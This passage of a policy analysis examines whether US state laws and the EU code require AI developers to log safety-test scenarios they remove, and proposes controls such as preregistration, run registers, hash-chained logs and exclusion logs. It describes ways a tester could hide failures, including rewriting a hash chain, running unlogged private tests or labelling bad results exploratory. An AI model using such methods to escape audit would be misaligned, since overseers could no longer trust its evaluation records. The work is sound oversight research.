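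Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), written that August, describes an earlier draft of the act that included rules for auditors and required audit reports to be kept for five years. The act that the governor signed a month later requires no audits.

A company can create a stricter duty for itself through its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can penalise them if they don't. METR (2025) has published a template for these frameworks, based on the EU code, that includes a heading for record keeping. If a company promised under that heading to log every removed test item, it would arguably breach SB 53 if it then removed 30 items without logging them. A vague promise would be much harder to enforce, which gives companies a reason to be vague.

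Only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The maximum equals 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. The act gives the state no specific right to inspect test files, so the Attorney General would have to use general powers of investigation or obtain the list of runs in a lawsuit.

The first evidence of a violation might come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the act and report it to the Attorney General. A grader who noticed that 10 failures were missing from the evaluation records might qualify. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting process and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

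These duties come from SB 53 as signed in September 2025. Anyone applying them now should also check California's 2026 measures SB 813 and AB 1405.

### New York and the word "omissions"

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules on published summaries, redactions and false statements are nearly identical to California's, including the good-faith exemption. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

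The original version would have fitted the invented case better. According to the National Law Review, it barred knowing falsehoods in a developer's documents under the act and covered materially misleading "omissions" as well as statements. The final text does not include "omissions". A statement can still mislead because of what it leaves out, but a company's lawyers would surely point to the deletion. However, the final ban doesn't require proof that the company knew its statement was misleading.

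The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. The act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a grader in New York would have to rely on other laws for protection.

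New York could fill the gap without passing another law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would support safety and transparency. It could require companies to disclose how many items they planned, graded and removed for each published test. Until it does, the company has no express duty in New York to disclose the 30 scenarios, and the Attorney General would have to argue that the published rate was misleading.

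### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

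These details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of SB 315 whose wording may differ from the signed act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same basic rules on audits, summaries and redacted text in the final act.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor checking the 2.0 per cent rate could reasonably ask for the test plan and a list of every run. The developer can require the auditor to read these documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, but this wouldn't stop the auditor from comparing 380 with 350.

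It is less clear whether the auditor has to check the rate. The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that bans misleading statements, so the auditor arguably has to consider whether published results are misleading. But law firms including Wilson Sonsini describe the audit as covering compliance with the act's framework requirements. On that narrower reading, the auditor could confirm that the company had published a framework and followed its procedures, and would not have to recalculate the rate.

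The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. It must also describe any material breaches and be signed by the lead auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. That seems right for the company's general procedures, but a yearly audit could come many months after a model's launch, so a wrong failure rate could be public for months before the audit.

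The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary of the findings within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer must also keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The engrossed text entitles the state to see only a redacted report, although another clause covers the possibility that officials hold an unredacted copy. By contrast, the EU's AI Office is entitled to an almost unredacted Model Report.

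Illinois also requires summaries of assessments and results in a machine-readable format, to help people verify claims about models. This format would make it easier to compare hundreds of published rates, but it wouldn't reveal that a summary listing 350 scenarios had left out another 30.

| Question | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company publish results? | A high-level summary, where necessary; the AI Office gets full results | Summaries | Summaries | Machine-readable summaries |
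| What records must it keep? | Evaluation descriptions and results, for 10 years | Redacted text, for 5 years | Redacted text, for 5 years | Redacted text, for 5 years; audit report, for the period of deployment plus 5 years |
| Who must approve the results? | The company chooses, but must assign risk roles | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named; the lead auditor signs the audit |
| Must an outsider check? | Usually, by testing the model | No | No | Yes, through a yearly compliance audit |
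| Is a misleading omission punishable? | Yes, under the AI Act, in replies to the Commission | Arguably, as a misleading statement | Arguably, as a misleading statement | Arguably, as a misleading statement |

### The White House Accord

Unlike the AI Act and the state acts, the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI has linked its embedded evaluator programme to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

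If the invented company had signed the accord, dropping the 30 scenarios might break a promise but would not by itself break a law. The state acts could still apply if the company falsely claimed to have kept its commitments under the accord, because that might be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The case for and against specific record rules

Neither the EU code nor the three state acts expressly require a company to list the items it removed from a test. The California Legislature found that some developers' reporting is not consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". These findings are a good reason for a more specific rule, but SB 53 requires only summaries, which two companies could write in completely different ways.

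According to the European Commission's code, companies should document information before a serious incident occurs because, by the time they learn of one, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten. The same can happen to the reasons for dropping 30 scenarios, especially if the reviewers change jobs before anyone asks.

A specific rule could also help honest companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that penalties for misleading statements encourage companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries, but they can still keep those summaries vague. If the law specified which counts to disclose, companies would have less reason to fear being penalized for publishing a detailed table.

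The usual objection to detailed records is the burden of producing them. The code acknowledges that assessing systemic risk takes significant time and resources, and calls for documentation in proportion to the risk. It allows smaller companies to provide less detail, and California's findings similarly warn against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. This is a good reason not to make a start-up document every practice run, but a weak reason to exempt a developer with more than $500 million in revenue that has already graded 380 scenarios and only has to record why it dropped 30.

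Standardising too early is a more serious risk. The code calls finding the best safety methods "an evolving challenge" and lets companies use alternatives that work at least as well. A law written around 400 separate scenarios might make little sense for a test in which hundreds of AI agents work together for a week, because even the number of runs in such a test is debatable. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to define the unit they count in and report removals in that unit, without prescribing how to test. Regulators such as New York's new office could also revise detailed rules more easily than a legislature could amend an act.

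California's lawmakers exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records law because disclosing their contents could threaten public safety. The code lets companies remove details from public summaries if publishing them would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. But the AI Office receives nearly unredacted reports and must keep them confidential, so the danger of publishing a record is not a reason to withhold it from a regulator.

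## Controls against silent removal and the evidence from clinical trials

A company can keep an exclusion log even where no law expressly requires one. Several other procedures would also make it harder to remove a failure without leaving a trace. Each catches only some losses. Most of the evidence on how such controls work comes from clinical trials.

### A dated plan and numbered runs

For the invented test, a preregistered plan, dated before anyone saw results, would state the 400 scenarios, the model version, the grading method, the rule for invalid scenarios and the failure rate that would stop the release. If the system card later reported on 350 scenarios, anyone with the plan could see that 50 were missing. They could also see whether the company had changed the failure rate that would stop the release after the results came in.

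*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register the harm categories, the sampling strategy, the decision criteria and the failure rate they want to be able to detect. Listing the categories helps with coverage because a reader would notice if the plan listed ten and the card reported only eight, but it would not reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, which would be missing from both.

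A plan is more convincing if an outsider dates it. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a study of how language models repeat rejected suggestions, relied on timestamps in its own registration files and used no outside registry. Readers can compare those timestamps with a ledger of every model call, but both records come from the same team. Readers can still use the plan to see how much is missing from one experiment, which stopped after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls because a shared account reached its spending limit.

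A company can get a plan dated without revealing its test questions. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file, and sends the hash to an independent timestamping service. Changing a single character in the file would produce a different hash, so the company can't swap in another plan later. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal by the developer of a tool that does this, states that the hash proves the criteria came first, not that the result is correct, and that the tool doesn't yet link a plan to evidence from the run. A company could also file ten secret plans and reveal only the one that suited its results, unless the service published how many plans the company had filed.

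A run register gives every run a number at launch, before anyone knows the result, and keeps the number even if the run crashes. If a team runs the whole test five times and publishes the third attempt, the register lists all five. The team would also have to label practice runs as practice at launch.

UK AISI's Inspect software does part of this job by writing a log for every task a tester evaluates. By default, it saves the log in a folder inside the tester's working directory, so a company would also need to copy the logs to storage that the testers can't edit.

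### How a chain of hashes reveals a deletion

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete them. One way to enforce this is to have each entry include the hash of the previous one. Suppose entry 41 records a pass, entry 42 a failure and entry 43 another pass. Entry 43 contains the hash of entry 42, which depends on entry 41, and so on back to the start. If someone deletes entry 42, the hash in entry 43 no longer matches the entry before it.

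*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small working version. A program recalculates the chain from the first entry and reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch.

Someone with full control of the log could delete entry 42 and recalculate every later hash to make the chain consistent again. They could also cut off the last few entries, since no later entry would conflict with the deletion. To prevent this, the company has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, because a rewritten or shortened chain would not match the outsider's copy.

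*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a system of this kind that records the actions of AI agents and posts hashes to a public blockchain. On simulated workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. Posting the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so cost is a poor reason not to keep such a log.

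Most companies wouldn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say a timestamping service may be simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor.

An outsider can check the chain without reading the transcripts, which is useful if they contain dangerous biological information. However, a company could delete the transcript of scenario 42 and leave its hash in place. The chain would prove that the transcript had existed, but an auditor could no longer read it.

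### Runs that never enter the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system protects the events that reach the recorder but can't guarantee that every event does. They say explicitly that it doesn't aim for completeness.

An engineer at the invented company could therefore run the 400 scenarios on a separate machine on Monday, find 17 failures, rewrite the most troublesome scenarios and run the official test on Tuesday. Tuesday's log would show no sign of this. It also wouldn't show that nobody had planned a poisoning test, because a test that was never run has no entry to delete.

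To find Monday's run, the company needs a record that the testers don't control. For example, the servers that host the model can count requests. If they handled 800 test requests that week and the register lists 400, someone has to explain the difference. The company could also have the servers refuse test requests without a register number, although that wouldn't stop someone with a separate copy of the model. To find the missing poisoning test, somebody has to compare the plan with a hazard list written by people outside the testing team.

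### An exclusion log for three scenarios

Suppose the company also runs a smaller test of 100 scenarios. One run crashes, and graders mark 6 of the other 99 as failures. The team then removes two of the graded scenarios. Its exclusion log might look like this:

| Scenario | Reason | Grade before removal | Date | Proposer | Approver | Effect on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | The run crashed during a long answer, and so did the retry | None | 3 March | Test engineer | Quality reviewer | 6.1% without it; 6.0% if it had passed, 7.0% if it had failed |
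| 42 | The instructions contradict each other | Failure | 5 March | Lead grader | Quality reviewer | Falls from 6.1% to 5.1% |
| 88 | The scenario and a safe answer were in the training data | Pass | 5 March | Test engineer | Quality reviewer | Rises from 5.1% to 5.2% |

The flow table follows directly from the log:

| Stage | Scenarios left | Removed at this stage | Known failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
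| In the fixed plan | 100 | None | Not yet known |
| Ran to the end | 99 | Scenario 17 | Not yet known |
| Received a grade | 99 | None | 6 |
| In the published rate | 97 | Scenarios 42 and 88 | 5 |

The card would report a failure rate of 5.2 per cent (5 of 97). A reader who knew only that three scenarios were missing could place the rate for all 100 anywhere from 5 to 8 per cent. The log would narrow that range to between 6 and 7 per cent.

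The company should also log removal requests that the reviewer refused. An auditor would want to know if a team had asked to remove twelve failures and no passes, even if the reviewer had refused every request.

### Independent approval and re-grading

The quality reviewer in the example should be someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Ideally, the reviewer sees the scenario and the proposed reason but not the grade, since the instructions in scenario 42 contradict each other whether the model passed or failed. This arrangement catches convenient exclusions with weak reasons, but it doesn't reveal whether the team looked for faults only in scenarios the model failed, so the reviewer could also ask the team to examine a random set of passes.

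Reporting the result with and without exclusions takes less judgement. Here the two rates are 5.2 per cent and 6.1 per cent (6 of 99). *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between AI agents, reported its results both ways for a preregistered rule that removed 27 questions from part of the analysis. Three of its findings held either way, while two were unclear without those questions. It also discloses that an exclusion rule had once reversed a pilot's conclusion in favour of the design under test. Reporting both rates doesn't help, though, if the company leaves out the whole test.

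Random re-grading checks the removals afterwards. An auditor mixes a random sample of removed scenarios with retained ones and gives them to new graders, who don't know which are which. If the team was wrong to remove 6 of the 30 scenarios it removed from the larger test, a random sample of 10 of those 30 would include at least one of the 6 about 93 per cent of the time.

The auditor needs the retained scenarios for comparison because graders can be inconsistent, and the auditor could otherwise mistake ordinary inconsistency for a wrongful removal. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, an AI judge received the same requests a day later, and its agreement with its earlier answers was 0.78, below the 0.99 the study had required.

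Staff who are protected when they report problems can reveal losses that don't appear in any record, such as Monday's unofficial run, which a colleague may have seen. Anthropic's protections for staff don't clearly cover unrecorded removals. A company could close this gap by making every unlogged run or removal a breach of its rules, but someone would still have to notice the problem and be willing to report it.

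### Large heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has used public registration long enough to have some evidence on its effects. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each with direct costs above $500,000 a year.

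Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8 per cent) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

Registration could explain the drop because researchers have to declare their primary outcome in advance and can't pick the most favorable one at the end. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones if researchers hadn't had to declare their outcomes.

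Kaplan and Irvin also tested whether newer trials had compared drugs with tougher alternatives, but the share that used a placebo barely changed, from 60 to 64 per cent. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these two changes from the effect of registration, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the link causal.

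Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials probably registered after their work began, since they received their first funding before the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. They may still have registered before anyone saw the results.

Disappointing results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials, and only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The drop in the heart trials is too large to be explained by chance, but it is only suggestive evidence for registration.

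### Outcomes switched in leading journals

Registration doesn't stop researchers from changing their outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol or, if that wasn't available, its registry entry from before the trial began, and counted only changes that the paper didn't disclose.

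Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 per cent) had discrepancies that needed a correction. The papers omitted planned outcomes and included 365 new ones without labelling them as new. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which requires authors to disclose such changes.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *JAMA* rejected every letter, as did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which said it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report.

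The project had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduced switching. It also didn't judge whether particular changes made a treatment look better. But outsiders could use the earlier plans to prove that outcomes had changed, which nobody outside the invented company could do for its 30 scenarios. Each trial took one to seven hours to check, and a registered AI test plan would achieve little unless someone spent a similar time comparing it with the system card.

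The team also published its coding sheets, which helped others check its work. Feedback revealed two errors among the 756 discrepancies the team had identified.

### Audit trails and independent quality units

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, a computer system must log the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. If an AI test followed such a rule, its records would still show the original grade after reviewers overturned it. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes the same expectation for clinical trials, where critical steps such as randomisation or a protocol change must leave a trail that inspectors can check months or years later.

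The agency's rules on good laboratory practice apply to safety studies done before a product reaches people, including animal tests. They require each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit whose members are independent of the staff running the study they inspect. The unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, checks the final report against the raw data and signs a statement that goes into the report.

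An AI company could copy this arrangement almost directly. The master schedule would be a run register, and the signed statement would make someone responsible for the numbers, which the AI companies' approval rules mostly fail to do. The unit reports to the laboratory's management, so it is independent of the study but not of the laboratory. The rules are evidence that regulated laboratories can work this way, but they are not an experiment and can't show how many improper removals the controls prevent.

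### Where AI tests differ from clinical trials

A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, while a developer testing an AI system for harmful behaviour hopes to find none. A weak test therefore works against the drug company but makes the developer's system look safer. So an AI test plan has to specify how hard the testers will try to draw out failures, as well as how they will count them.

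AI tests are also far cheaper to repeat. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try. Vaccaro is replying to an argument by Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". In a simulation, 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring (the pull of a first number on later estimates) produced results ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have chosen almost any conclusion.

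The ease of repeating tests is also a problem for preregistration, since a team could run a test fifty times in private and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro's template calls for researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A team could lie, so the disclosure works best alongside a run register.

Unlike publishing a trial protocol, publishing test questions can spoil the test. A developer can instead publish a hash of the test plan or share the plan with a credible third party, as McCaslin and colleagues allow for planned interpretations of results. Even private questions become less reliable with reuse. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a content-writing system, barred its team from tuning a later version on a test set the team had already seen and then presenting the same set as independent evidence.

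Unlike a drug during a trial, an AI model may change every week. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes use of these changes by having researchers commit to a plan before the model for their final test comes out. The plan includes a rule for choosing that model and another for discarding it and moving to the next if too many of its answers are invalid. A safety team could register one plan for all snapshots of a coming model. The team shouldn't copy the discard rule, because the company might still release the discarded model.

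### Strict plans and exploration

The main objection to strict registration is that open-ended exploration finds real problems, as it did when OpenAI's staff used the company's model for long tasks. A team can also commit too early to a bad plan. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* set thresholds in advance that its AI judges couldn't reach, and estimates that a pilot with about 2 per cent of the final number of calls would have revealed this. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that registration can also add stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

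Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory. They can also register a plan in stages, with a rule such as switching to harder items if a pilot score exceeds 90 per cent.

Labels need an extra safeguard in safety testing, because a company could call every bad result exploratory and leave it out of the card. One way to prevent this is to treat failures and passes differently. A failure found through exploration is still good evidence that the model can behave badly, but a pass is weaker evidence because the team may have kept changing the test until the model passed. A card could therefore include serious failures from any source but base a claim of a low failure rate only on a registered test.

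### Current use by AI developers and testers

Few AI testers seem to use these controls publicly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but the field was filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. The platform gathers most of its data automatically, so it could miss some plans, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

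*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, notes that recent system cards from some of the largest developers include very little information about whether the company ran benchmarks it didn't report. It proposes a protocol in which evaluators set goals, design the test, register the plan and then document every departure from it. The protocol is meant especially for small and medium-sized teams, which often have no established procedure.

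The developer of the timestamping tool read 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. In a funding request on Manifund, the developer reports that readers could work out the rule for passing in only 3 of them. This count needs checking because it comes from one person who is seeking money to fix the problem. The developer also acknowledges that adoption of such tools is close to zero, and that an assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Internal practice may therefore be better than the public record suggests.

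Epoch AI offers the clearest public example of open evaluation logs. For each question in the benchmarks it runs, an online viewer shows the prompt, the model's response and the score. Readers can recalculate a score or look for a missing question, but they can't tell whether Epoch AI ran the test at other times. These benchmarks measure capability, not safety. For a biological weapons test, a company could publish the hashes and an exclusion log instead of the transcripts.

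No large developer is publicly known to issue an exclusion log with its system cards. OpenAI has come closest, with its September guidelines on training records.
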